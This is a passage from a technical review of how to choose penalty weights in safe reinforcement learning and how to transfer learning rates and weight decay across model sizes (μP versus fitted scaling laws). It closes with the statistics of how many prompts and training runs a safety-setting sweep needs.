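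The researchers tested eight fixed values of λ from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks. They capped the adaptive multiplier at the largest value up to which the agent's reward stayed above 75% of its level at λ = 0. For comparison, they also picked the fixed λ with the fewest budget violations among the values up to that cap whose reward was not clearly below that at λ = 0. The last four columns compare this fixed λ with the adaptive multiplier on new tasks.

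| Environment | Upper bound | Fixed λ | Reward, fixed | Reward, adaptive | Episodes over budget, fixed | Episodes over budget, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (grid world) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.831 | 0.832 | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| PointGoal (navigation) | 30 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.164 | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| CarGoal (navigation) | 10 | 0.3 | 0.484 | 0.461 | 18.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 10 | 0.3 | 220.8 | 218.5 | 18.0% | 15.8% |
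| Ant (running) | 30 | 10 | 274.4 | 286.4 | 17.4% | 18.4% |

One rule gave upper bounds on the penalty weight that differed by a factor of 30 between environments. The tested weights were about three times apart, so we know only that the reward crossed the 75% line somewhere between 1 and 3 in DarkRoom and between 30 and 100 in PointGoal and Ant. Ignoring noise, the true difference is therefore at least tenfold. Units probably don't explain it, because the researchers had divided the costs by their standard deviation in each environment.

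The fixed values are less precisely determined. Three of the five are 0.3, the lowest value tested, so there are no results from smaller values to compare them with. In HalfCheetah, 0.3 hardly changed the agent's behavior. In CarGoal, no tested value met the second rule, and the researchers used 0.3 because its reward came closest. A smaller λ would probably have passed, since the rule compares reward with the reward at λ = 0.

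A larger multiplier didn't always make the agent safer, either. If the agent's history is held fixed, the average predicted cost of its next action can't rise with λ, because

d(average ĉ)/dλ = −Var(ĉ).

But different actions lead to different situations, and ĉ covers only the next step. In PointGoal and CarGoal, the share of episodes over budget sometimes rose as λ increased. A search that assumes a larger penalty means fewer violations could therefore choose the wrong value.

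The adaptive multiplier had a lower average cost than the fixed one in four of the five environments, all but Ant. Some of this advantage may come from penalizing cost more heavily rather than from adapting the penalty. On training tasks, the adaptive multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of its upper bound on average, which in PointGoal means 7.5 or more, compared with a fixed value of 1.

### Why another method seemed insensitive

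Results from Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, seem to conflict with this. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, also adapts a penalty weight during training and caps it. They tried caps of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and infinity on six simulated robots with speed limits. A cap of 2 worked best, but removing the cap lowered reward by only 0.3% on average.

The experiments varied the cap on the multiplier, which was free to adapt below it. A cap matters only if the multiplier reaches it, and in two tasks a cap of 1 was too low. Cost reached 0.61 of an unconstrained robot's in HalfCheetah and 0.62 in Swimmer, above the limit of about 0.5. A cap of 1 also had the highest average reward of the six tested, so a developer who looked only at reward would have chosen the one that broke the limit.

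The tasks were also more alike than Kwon and colleagues' environments, which ranged from a grid world to running robots. All six involved moving robots, and the researchers set each speed limit at half the speed the same robot reached without one. Kwon and colleagues also set the step size η equal to their bound, so the bound controlled how fast the multiplier moved as well as how high it could go. And FOCOPS keeps training the policy as the penalty changes, so the agent can learn a new way to earn reward, while an agent with fixed parameters can adjust much less.

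Some adaptive multipliers are more sensitive to the cap. When Zhang, Vuong and Ross ran the same test on PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm, average reward was 66% of an unconstrained agent's reward when the cap was 1, but only 55% when there was no cap.

FOCOPS has a second setting, a temperature that controls how strongly each update favors better actions. Of ten values tested, 1.5 was best on average, and the others did 7.4% worse on average. Those averages hide differences between robots. The best tested temperature was 1.0 for HalfCheetah, 2.5 for Humanoid and 4.0 for Swimmer, and using 1.5 instead gave up 11%, 7% and 14% of the reward. (These regrets are probably a little too high, because each best value is the winner among ten noisy results.)

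### Controlling the multiplier

Adaptive multipliers tend to overshoot. The ordinary update keeps raising λ while the cost is above the limit, so λ peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. The agent then becomes too cautious, λ falls for too long, and the cycle repeats.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a remedy from control engineering. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that set the multiplier:

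λ = max(0, K_P · (C − d) + K_I · I + K_D · D).

The proportional term responds to the current excess cost. The integral term is the running sum of past excesses, never allowed below zero, and using it alone gives essentially the ordinary penalty update. The derivative term is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell, so it can raise the penalty before the agent reaches the limit.

A simplified version of their analysis shows why the proportional term helps. Let e be the excess cost, and suppose that the cost falls at a rate of a for each unit by which λ exceeds the level that would hold it steady. With only the first two terms,

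e″ + a·K_P · e′ + a·K_I · e = 0.

This is the equation of a spring with friction, and K_P supplies the friction. Without K_P, the cost in this equation would swing around the limit forever, though real training has some friction of its own. The swings disappear when K_P is at least 2√(K_I/a). With K_I = 0.001, that threshold is about 0.06 if a is 1 and about 0.6 if a is 0.01. The right K_P therefore depends on how quickly the agent responds to the penalty, which differs between tasks.

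In experiments with simulated robots, Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term made K_I much easier to choose. In one task with a four-legged robot, values of K_I between about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹ gave both a steady cost and a high reward. They also showed that multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the best λ and all three gains by ten, much as the effect of a KL coefficient depends on the scale of the reward. To correct for this, they rescaled the cost's influence on training to match the reward's, a method Spoor and colleagues later used. Training then went almost identically when rewards were a tenth or ten times their usual size.

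Later results are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. Spoor and colleagues found that neither was consistently better, but they tested only one set of gains, with K_P and K_I both at 10⁻⁴ and K_D at zero. With equal gains, the proportional term adds only as much as one extra step of the running sum, so this barely tested proportional control. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that both kinds of multiplier still oscillate and break limits, and that a more elaborate controller reduced violations by up to 74%.

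An adaptive method spares developers from choosing λ, but they must still choose a starting value, a step size or set of gains, and often a cap. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a widely used toolkit, warns that reward may suffer if the starting value or step size is too high, and that the agent may break the limit if they are too low. These settings need their own sweeps. Kwon and colleagues chose their step size in DarkRoom by testing 1, 3 and 10 times the upper bound. The lowest value performed best, and they used it in all five environments without testing anything lower.

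### Choosing the limit

The developer also has to choose the limit, d, which is easier to reason about than λ because it is in units of cost, such as hazards touched per episode. But a limit on average cost can fail to distinguish frequent small overruns from rarer large ones. In Kwon and colleagues' Ant environment, the agent with the adaptive multiplier went over budget in 18% of episodes, by about 12 each time, and an agent without one went over in 36%, by about 6 each time. The average excess across all episodes was about 2.2 for both.

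Single training runs can also differ widely from the average. Under one adaptive method, Hopper's cost averaged 24.5 at a limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 6.2. If runs follow a normal distribution with that spread, nearly half of them break the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than they need. Under the same assumption, keeping 95% of Hopper runs below 25 would require an average of about 15. That is on the steep part of Hopper's frontier, where each unit of cost reduction also reduces reward by a large amount.

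## Carrying learning rates and weight decay from small models to large ones

In safe reinforcement learning, a penalty weight tuned on one task often fails on the next. Researchers have had more success with the learning rate, which they can often tune on a small model and, after a known adjustment, reuse on a much larger one.

Training changes a model in many small steps. At each step the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, picks a direction that should reduce the loss, and the *learning rate* η sets how far the parameters move. If η is too small the model learns slowly, and if it is too large training becomes unstable. *Weight decay*, λ, also shrinks the parameters slightly toward zero at each step. In AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models, one step for a parameter w is roughly

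w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · s,

where s is a direction that AdamW rescales to a standard size. The *width* n is the length of the list of activations that passes from layer to layer. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters in those layers.

### Fitting how the best rate changes

One approach is to find the best learning rate at several small scales and extend the trend. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at seven learning rates, fitted a parabola to loss against the logarithm of the rate, and took its turning point as the best value. With N parameters and D tokens, the best rates followed

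η* ∝ N^−0.22 · D^−0.35.

Doubling the model's size lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. The runs stopped at about 120 billion tokens, and the researchers extrapolated the losses to 500 billion before applying the rule at that length. A recommendation for a larger model trained on 500 billion tokens therefore extrapolates in both model size and training length.

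*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) varied only the amount of training data, from 10.4 to 166.4 billion tokens, for a model with 208 million parameters. The fitted best learning rate fell from about 0.015 to 0.006, in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.32, and stayed well inside the tested range of 0.004 to 0.018. Predicting each best rate from the others gave an average error of 1.5%. Most of these predictions were for amounts of data between those used in the fit, so they are weak evidence about much longer runs.

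### Rescaling the model so that the best rate stays put

The other approach changes how a model's internal settings depend on its width, so that one learning rate suits every width. The best-known set of rules for this is *maximal update parameterization*, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived in 2021 while studying infinitely wide networks.

The main rule follows from how a hidden layer computes its output. Each output value is a weighted sum of n inputs, and a training step changes each weight by about the learning rate, η. If the inputs have a typical size of 1 and all the weight changes push the sum in the same direction, the output changes by about nη. With η = 0.001, the output changes by about 0.13 at a width of 128 and 2.05 at a width of 2,048. The second model is 16 times as wide, so dividing its η by 16 brings the change back to about 0.13.

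The embedding layer, by contrast, can keep the same learning rate at any width. It is a table with a list of n numbers for each token, and the model looks up a token's list without summing anything, so changing each number by η changes each output value by η.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) compared μP with a standard parameterization in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*. To make the comparison clearer, they wrote the standard version with the hidden layers' factor of 1/n already applied to every layer.

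| Part of the model | What the rule sets | Standard | μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | learning rate | η/n | η |
| Hidden layers | learning rate | η/n | η/n |
| Last layer | learning rate | η/n | η/n |
| Last layer | variance of the initial weights | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Layer normalization | learning rate | η/n | η |
| Attention | divisor for the scores | √d | d |

An attention score is a sum of d products, where d is the size of an attention head. The sum grows as √d if the products have random signs, but as d if most have the same sign. μP divides the score by d because the two vectors being multiplied come from the same input and tend to align during training. In both versions, weight decay rises wherever the learning rate falls, so their product ηλ doesn't depend on width.

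The two approaches are closely related, because a developer who has fitted a rule such as η* ∝ 1/n can define a new setting, η × n, whose best value does not change with n. A constant best value is therefore not enough to show that one method transfers better than another. Kalra and Barkeshli propose three measures for comparing methods.

### A parabola that changes with width

Loss usually rises gradually when the learning rate is too low and steeply when it is too high. Plotting it against ν = log₂ η makes the curve more symmetric, and an increase of 1 in ν means doubling the rate. Near the best value, Kalra and Barkeshli treat the curve as a parabola,

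L(ν; n) = L*(n) + ½ · H(n) · (ν − ν*(n))²,

whose floor, center and curvature each follow a power law in width:

- L*(n) = L*(∞) + A · n^−α is the loss at the best learning rate.
- ν*(n) = ν*(∞) + B · n^−β is the logarithm of the best learning rate.
- H(n) = C · n^γ is the curvature.

*Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) offers a small independent check of the parabola. It used μP on two mixture-of-experts models, with 5.6 and 20.7 billion parameters, the second twice as wide as the first. Parabolas fitted to the losses at four learning rates had nearly the same center and curvature for both models, and the losses at a fifth rate, left out of the fit, fell on the curves. The check is limited because the fifth rate lay between tested ones and the width only doubled.

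The first measure, the *fit error*, is the average squared gap between the measured losses and the full formula. For μP it was 0.0034, a typical gap of about 0.06. That is large compared with the differences in loss between neighboring learning rates, although the average includes runs with losses up to 35% above the best. Kalra and Barkeshli calculated this error on the same widths they had fitted, so it doesn't test predictions for a wider model.

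The second measure is the *robustness exponent*,

κ = α − 2β + γ,

which describes how costly an error in the learning rate becomes as models get wider. The third is the *lost performance at scale*, the gap between a method's L*(∞) and the lowest L*(∞) among the methods compared. This is an extrapolation to infinite width, and a better method outside the comparison would increase it.

### How to read the robustness exponent

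To get κ, Kalra and Barkeshli measure the loss above L*(∞) in units of A · n^−α, the part that a wider model could still remove. They measure the logarithm of the learning rate in units of B · n^−β, the distance that the optimum still has to move. In these units the curvature is proportional to n^κ. (The paper's formula puts B² in the denominator of the constant instead of the numerator, but that doesn't affect κ.)

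A 16-fold increase in width multiplies the normalized curvature by 16^κ, which is one quarter if κ is −0.5 and four if κ is +0.5. A negative κ is therefore supposed to mean that mistakes matter less in wider models, but this depends on the kind of mistake. κ is −0.5 when, for instance, α = 0.5, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.5.

| Quantity | Change when width grows 16-fold |
|---|---|
| Loss that a wider model could still remove | ÷ 4 |
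| Distance of the optimum from its limit | ÷ 8 |
| Ordinary curvature | × 4 |
| Relative cost of an error proportional to that distance | ÷ 4 |
| Relative cost of a fixed error, such as doubling the best rate | × 16 |

The last two rows give the added loss as a share of the loss that could still be removed. If a developer's error comes from the optimum's remaining drift, it shrinks as models get wider, and κ describes how this share changes. But an error from a coarse grid or noisy small runs doesn't shrink, so its share scales as n^(α + γ), which can rise even when κ is negative.

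κ is also hard to estimate when transfer works well. Under μP the best learning rate barely moved between the narrowest and widest models, and two opposite values of β describe that equally well. With β near zero the formula for ν* is a constant, and with a very large β the optimum reaches its limit almost at once. Kalra and Barkeshli prefer the large value in such cases and cap every exponent at 2.

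The reported κ for μP is −2.64. If β was at the cap, then α + γ is 1.36, and the same measurements would have given a κ of about +1.4 with the near-zero β (this reference's calculation). The nearly constant best learning rate is therefore better evidence for transfer under μP than the negative κ.

### Most of the benefit came from the embedding layer

Kalra and Barkeshli trained models at eight widths from 128 to 2,048, with 20 learning rates and eight strengths of weight decay at each width. They repeated this for all 16 combinations of the four differences between the standard parameterization and μP, in two training regimes. The roughly 41,000 runs took an estimated 160,000 processor-hours. In the first regime, every model trained for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens.

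The standard version did surprisingly well on two of the three measures. It lost only slightly more performance than μP, and its κ was −3.5. But training was unstable near the best learning rate, which made the loss curves noisy and the fit error about three times as large.

Changing only the embedding layer's learning rate removed this weakness. The standard version with μP's embedding rate matched μP on all three measures, and μP with the standard embedding rate became unstable. The standard rule divides the embedding rate by n, so the rate is 16 times lower at a width of 2,048 than at 128.

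Lowering the embedding rate partway through a μP run increased the final loss by 0.1 to 0.2, with a larger increase for earlier switches. Raising the rate early in a standard run removed the instability. In image classifiers, using μP's rate for the first layer alone similarly removed most of the drift in the best learning rate.

Adding μP's attention divisor to the standard version gave a κ of 0.51, and removing it from μP gave 0.88, so the divisor seemed to help one version and hurt the other. Raising the normalization layers' learning rate in the standard version produced the lowest extrapolated loss, but the fit error was about ten times as large, so a developer who tuned that version on small models could be badly wrong about the large one.

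These results come from one seed per configuration, one dataset of web text, and models with 12 layers and at most about one billion parameters. The large gaps in fit error are probably real, since they recur across many runs. The values of κ are less certain, because each combines three fitted exponents and Kalra and Barkeshli give no intervals for them.

### Weight decay helps one measure and hurts another

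With a fixed number of steps, a little weight decay made the loss curves easier to fit, but more of it raised the loss at scale. The lost performance grew from about 0.01 to about 1 at the largest weight decay values, while κ showed no clear trend. A developer who chose settings only for predictability could therefore pick a weight decay that makes the large model much worse.

The second regime used 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The loss penalty mostly disappeared, but transfer became less robust. Without weight decay, κ was negative for most versions, but it rose to about zero as weight decay increased.

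The likely cause is that wider models now trained for longer. The number of parameters, and with it the number of training steps, grows roughly as the square of the width n, so a model 16 times as wide trains for about 256 times as many steps. If ηλ stays the same, the total decay also grows about 256-fold. Kalra and Barkeshli tried making ηλ proportional to 1/n², which keeps the total constant. The best learning rate then moved less, but the shape of the loss curve still changed with width, so they leave open which rule is right.

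### Does weight decay do most of the work?

In *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation of why μP works. Dividing the learning rate by n makes sense if the weight changes all push a layer's output in the same direction, but they found that this holds only briefly at the start of training.

They express the relative change in a layer's output as the relative change in its weights times an alignment ratio, which compares how well the update and the existing weights line up with the inputs. μP's rules assume that this ratio grows with width n as √n. In language models based on Llama, it quickly fell to about 1 at every width. One reason is that each update averages over about a million tokens, so the effect of a token's own contribution on its output is mixed with interference from all the others.

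Once the ratio is about 1, wide and narrow models need the same relative change in their weights, and weight decay determines what that is. If successive steps point in random directions, each adds about η² to the square of a typical weight, while decay removes about 2ηλ times that square. The two balance when

w² = η / (2λ), so the relative change per step is η/w = √(2ηλ).

The relative change late in training depends on the learning rate η and weight decay λ only through their product, ηλ. Suppose a model becomes 16 times wider and μP divides η by 16. The relative change then falls to a quarter if λ is held fixed, but stays constant if λ rises 16-fold, as under the rule known as *independent weight decay*.

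The experiments supported this analysis. In models with up to one billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, the best learning rate transferred well with independent weight decay and poorly with a constant λ. Kosson and colleagues conclude that weight decay eventually cancels μP's reduction of the updates, leaving an early effect like *warmup*, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually.

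They tested this by removing μP's scaling and adding an exponential warmup that started at 1/16 of the usual rate. Transfer was good, although μP was still slightly more stable at high learning rates. Extending the ordinary linear warmup to half of training didn't work as well.

Kalra and Barkeshli reply that their most stable versions transferred reliably without weight decay, and that weight decay alone could not fix an unstable one. They agree that warmup matters. With μP, the curves were too noisy for reliable transfer when warmup lasted 1% to 5% of training, and a 10% warmup made them much smoother.

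The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In all their fixed-step experiments, Kalra and Barkeshli followed the independent rule, which keeps ηλ constant across widths, and varied only the strength of the weight decay. Kosson and colleagues compared that rule with the alternative. They also found that transfer partly survives without weight decay, because the weights keep growing until their relative changes no longer depend on the original learning rate. In their experiments, μP's scaling didn't change the embedding layer's learning rate, so they could not have seen the benefit Kalra and Barkeshli found there. For runs with the same number of steps, both papers support keeping the embedding rate high and, if there is weight decay, holding ηλ constant.

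Theory doesn't yet settle whether the best settings for a small model carry over to a large one. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across width covers only linear networks. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) adds that the optimal learning rate can converge as models widen without transfer being fast, and that the mathematics becomes harder when training length grows with width.

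### Longer training and larger batches

μP's rules are about width, and other changes in scale need rules of their own. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, combined several. The table gives one version for the hidden layers when one quantity grows by a factor of m. Batch size is the amount of text processed in each step.

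| What grows m-fold | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Width | ÷ m | × m |
| Depth, with each block's contribution divided by m | unchanged | unchanged |
| Batch size | × √m | × √m |
| Training tokens | ÷ √m | ÷ √m |

With three seeds per setting, the best learning rates for shorter and longer runs lined up closely under the last rule but did not transfer without it. The rule also makes ηλ inversely proportional to the number of tokens, which keeps the total decay constant, as in Kalra and Barkeshli's alternative.

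The exponent for training length is still uncertain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use 0.5 and cite an earlier study that found values from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on model size. The two fitted laws described earlier have exponents of 0.35 and 0.32. For a run 100 times longer, an exponent of 0.5 means dividing the learning rate by 10, while 0.32 means dividing it by 4.4. Part of the disagreement may come from how the learning rate changes during a run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues always lowered it along a cosine curve, while Zhou and colleagues held it constant after warmup.

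A setting that transfers successfully can also help less in a larger model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate settings for each type of layer at 50 million parameters. A model that used the same settings for every type needed 2.3 times as much training to catch up. At 1.3 billion parameters, the transferred settings still helped, but that factor had fallen to 1.32.

### Why depth is harder

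Researchers disagree about whether learning rates transfer across depth. The usual method divides each block's contribution by m^a, where m is the factor by which depth increases and a is between 0.5 and 1. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found good transfer at both ends of that range, contradicting earlier work that reported trouble at 0.5. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes transfer as uncontested when a is 1 and unsettled for other values. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a learning rate proportional to depth^−1.5, so doubling the depth would mean dividing the rate by about 2.8.

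In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (November 2026), Hou, Graham and Yurtsever tested μP without a correction for depth. They tuned an image model of width 128 with 12 blocks, then used μP to set the learning rate for larger models. They also tuned each larger model directly, so the regret is known. The accuracies are percentages on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test.

| Model | Blocks | μP from the small model | Tuned directly | Regret, points |
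|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 12 | 79.22 | 79.82 | 0.60 |
| ViT-B | 12 | 79.84 | 80.12 | 0.28 |
| Swin-T | 12 | 79.39 | 80.41 | 1.02 |
| Swin-B | 24 | 79.90 | 82.49 | 2.59 |

μP carried over well to ViT-B, which is six times as wide as the small model, but poorly to Swin-B, which has twice as many blocks. Swin-B also had lower training accuracy under μP than when tuned directly, and its test accuracy stalled until the learning rate began to fall. Both are consistent with a rate too high for a deep model.

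This evidence about depth is suggestive but not decisive. Each result comes from one seed, and Swin-B is also wider than Swin-T. The small model trained on CIFAR, whose images are much smaller, so the test also changed the data, and μP's developers had warned that settings might not transfer between datasets. The regrets are probably slightly too high, since each directly tuned result is the best of four to six runs.

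Hou and colleagues' own method failed in a similar way when they extended it to wider models. It uses a single learning-rate constant, which they chose from five values on 18 combinations of width, depth and dataset. The same value was best in almost every combination, and it was not at either end of the range they tried. Those combinations had widths from 128 to 256. The value still worked at 384, but from 512 upward, twice the largest width used to choose it, it caused a large loss of accuracy on CIFAR. Halving it brought every wide model back near its best. On ImageNet, however, the original value worked at a width of 768, so whether it failed at larger widths depended on the data.

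The curves were also lopsided, with accuracy falling slowly when the constant was too small and collapsing when it was too large. A developer who must extrapolate a learning rate should therefore choose a value somewhat below the prediction, much as a team unsure of the overoptimization peak should stop early.

### A direct comparison of the two approaches

Zhou and colleagues also compared their fitted rule with μP, after extending μP to cover depth, weight decay and training length. They tuned the μP version on a 2-billion-parameter model, then used each method to train models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The fitted rule did better at both sizes. After a final stage on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rule and 42.2% with μP. On CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

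Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer model designs have removed much of the problem that μP solves. Their models normalize the vectors that attention compares, and their activations stayed stable at larger widths without μP. When they calculated attention scores without this normalization, the scores grew with width, as μP's developers had described.

But the regret of the fitted rates is unknown, because Zhou and colleagues tested only the two predictions on the large models. They also note that their results cover only mixture-of-experts models and one kind of learning-rate schedule.

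### Low loss is a different target from safe behavior

Nearly all of this evidence concerns loss, though some results cover image classification and knowledge tests. None of the experiments measured toxicity, refusals or reward hacking. The best learning rate can differ even between two ordinary measures of performance. In Kosson and colleagues' image experiments, as the models became wider, smaller relative changes gave the lowest loss on the training images, but larger ones gave the lowest loss on new images. So a learning rate that transfers well for loss may transfer badly for a safety score.

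μP's rules also can't be applied directly to most safety settings. They follow from how sums over n inputs grow with width, and no similar argument says how the best share of toxic text or the best KL coefficient should change.

Kalra and Barkeshli note that their three measures could apply to any setting and any kind of scaling. For a safety setting, a team would replace loss with a safety score and find the setting's best value at several model sizes. The formula for how the optimum moves has three unknown constants, so fitting it would take three sizes and testing it would take at least a fourth. The KL weight against emergent misalignment is one of the few safety settings that researchers have carried to a larger model, but it has been swept at only one size.

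## What a sweep needs before it can support a recommendation

Testing whether a safety setting transfers would take sweeps at several model sizes, and published sweeps are usually much smaller. Three recent papers show how researchers choose such settings in practice. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) trains a short prefix that makes an existing model less toxic, biased or harmful. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) limits how far fine-tuning may weaken a model's safe answers. *Mitigating Capability Degradation in LLM Self-Improvement via Representation Geometry Regularization* (Tian and Long, 2026) adds two penalties meant to stop a model from losing abilities while it learns from its own answers. The table compares these papers with two projects from earlier sections.

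| Work | Setting | Values tried | Runs per value | Where swept | Check on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arif and colleagues | β in DPO | 3 | no repeats reported | toxicity only | none reported |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | three settings of a safety limit | 5, 4 and 2 | no repeats reported | one model, one task | none reported |
| Tian and Long | two penalty weights | 5 and 4 | no repeats reported | one mathematics test | two further tests |
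| Kaczér and colleagues | KL weight | 5 | 1 | one model, four subjects | reused on a larger model, no new sweep |
| Ding and colleagues | steering strength | 14 | no training needed | four models | separate calibration data |

### What the three sweeps support

Arif and colleagues' patch consists of 50 learned vectors placed before the user's text. They tried β at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. Between 0.1 and 0.3, toxicity fell from about 0.24 to 0.12, while perplexity, a measure of fluency where lower is better, rose from 10.8 to 13.2. At 0.7, toxicity improved only slightly more and perplexity passed 14. They call 0.3 the "knee" of the curve, the point after which further safety gains require a much larger loss of fluency.

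With three values of β, only the middle one can be a knee, so the sweep would have pointed to 0.3 whether the curve bent at 0.2 or at 0.5. The sweep does support a trade-off between toxicity and fluency, and a drop by half is probably more than noise. But the main experiments all used 0.1, so none of them tested the supposed knee on the other models or the other two risks. The direction of the effect is also surprising, because a larger β in DPO normally keeps a model closer to its reference. This is another reason to repeat the runs.

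Entesari and Fazlyab's method compares the fine-tuned model with the original on a set of safety examples. Write Δᵢ for the increase in loss on the safe answer to example i. Training must keep

(share of examples with Δᵢ > τ) ≤ α,

so τ is the largest acceptable deterioration and α is the share of examples allowed to exceed it. A third setting, β, controls how closely a smooth formula follows this all-or-nothing count. They varied one setting at a time, which gave nine different combinations, and chose τ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and β = 10 for three models and three tasks.

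The harm rate, measured on 700 prompts, ranged from 30.0% to 35.0% across the nine combinations. Accuracy on 200 questions ranged from 92.0% to 93.5%, a difference of three answers. The chosen combination had a harm rate of 32.0% and was not the best on either measure in any of the three sweeps. In the main experiments, its harm rate averaged 34.0% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. With that much noise, nine runs of a single setting would typically span about 9.5 points, nearly twice the 5 points observed. The sweep therefore supports the paper's claim that the method isn't very sensitive to these settings on this model and task. It doesn't identify a best value, and comparing two settings with one run each could still miss a real difference of several points.

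Tian and Long report that accuracy on AIME24, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, rose and then fell as each weight increased, and that the chosen values were inside both ranges. The sweep therefore brackets the optimum on AIME24, subject to noise that they don't report. However, they varied one weight while holding the other fixed. Both weights penalize changes in the same hidden activations, so the best value of one may depend on the other, and a better pair could be among the combinations they didn't test.

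AIME24 is also one of the three tests on which they report results. Across eight combinations of model and training method, the penalties raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on AIME24 and 1.4 points on each of the two tests not used to make the choice. We'd expect a larger gain on AIME24 if luck had influenced the choice, but the gap of about 0.7 points has a standard error of about 0.6, so it could be chance. The gains on the other two tests are good evidence that the method helps.

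### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose five settings are equally good, and each measured score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The highest of the five scores will exceed the true value by 1.16σ on average. The average excess is 0.85σ for three settings, 1.54σ for ten and 1.97σ for 25. It shrinks if one setting is much better than the others, because noise then rarely changes which setting scores highest.

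The setting with the lowest measured harm rate tends to look safer than it is. If five settings each have a true harm rate of 10% and a team tests each on 700 different prompts, the standard error of each measured rate is 1.13 points, and the lowest measured rate will typically be about 8.7%.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the same bias on public leaderboards, where the candidates are models instead of settings. They estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they lowered the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 new records set on that benchmark in 2025 beat the previous one by less than this correction.

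They also give a rule for how many tasks a benchmark needs. To keep the expected excess below ε, the number of tasks should be at least about

N = (δ/ε)²,

where δ is the expected maximum of the noise on a single task. In the example above, the noise on one prompt has a standard deviation of 0.3, so δ is 1.16 × 0.3, or 0.35. Keeping the bias below half a point takes about 4,900 prompts. Using the same prompts for every setting helps, because some of the noise then affects all of them equally. If the results have a correlation of ρ between settings, δ shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of prompts.

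When a team can't run more prompts, it can estimate the bias in the winner's score and subtract it. Xu and colleagues draw a smaller random sample of the tasks, with replacement, and find the winner on that sample. They compare the winner's score on the sample with its score on all the tasks, average the difference over 5,000 samples, and rescale it to the full number of tasks. When they chose the winner on half the tasks and checked it on the other half, the correction cut the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. But it corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks. A setting that won because of a lucky training seed will keep its advantage on every resample of the prompts, and only retraining can reveal that the seed was lucky.

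Using separate prompts for choosing and for scoring also removes the bias from lucky prompts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) freezes a shortlist of candidates, splits the test items at random, uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averages over many splits. The weighting favors better candidates only slightly. One scoring 80% gets a weight of 52.5% against one scoring 70%, so the reported figure is closer to an average of the shortlist than to the winner's score. A team deploying one setting should simply choose it on some prompts and report its score on others.

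### How many prompts and runs a comparison needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two harm rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts for each setting.

| Harm rates to tell apart | Prompts per setting |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,200 |
| 10% and 9% | 13,500 |
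| 1% and 0.8% | 35,000 |

The last row matters most for a model that is already fairly safe, since the same relative improvement takes eleven times as many prompts to detect at 1% as at 10%. Giving both settings the same prompts reduces the number needed, by about half if their results have a correlation of 0.5. Comparing one setting with four others increases it. If the team divides the 5% error rate among the four comparisons, telling 10% from 8% takes about 4,600 prompts.

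These numbers apply to two models that the team has already trained. A claim about the settings themselves also has to allow for differences between training runs. If repeated runs of one setting have a standard deviation of s, detecting a difference of D takes about

15.7 · (s/D)²

runs per setting, however many prompts each run gets. With s = 1 point and D = 2 points, that is four runs, or five if the team has to estimate s from the same runs. With Entesari and Fazlyab's spread of 3.2 points, it is about 40.

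### Testing whether there is a peak at all

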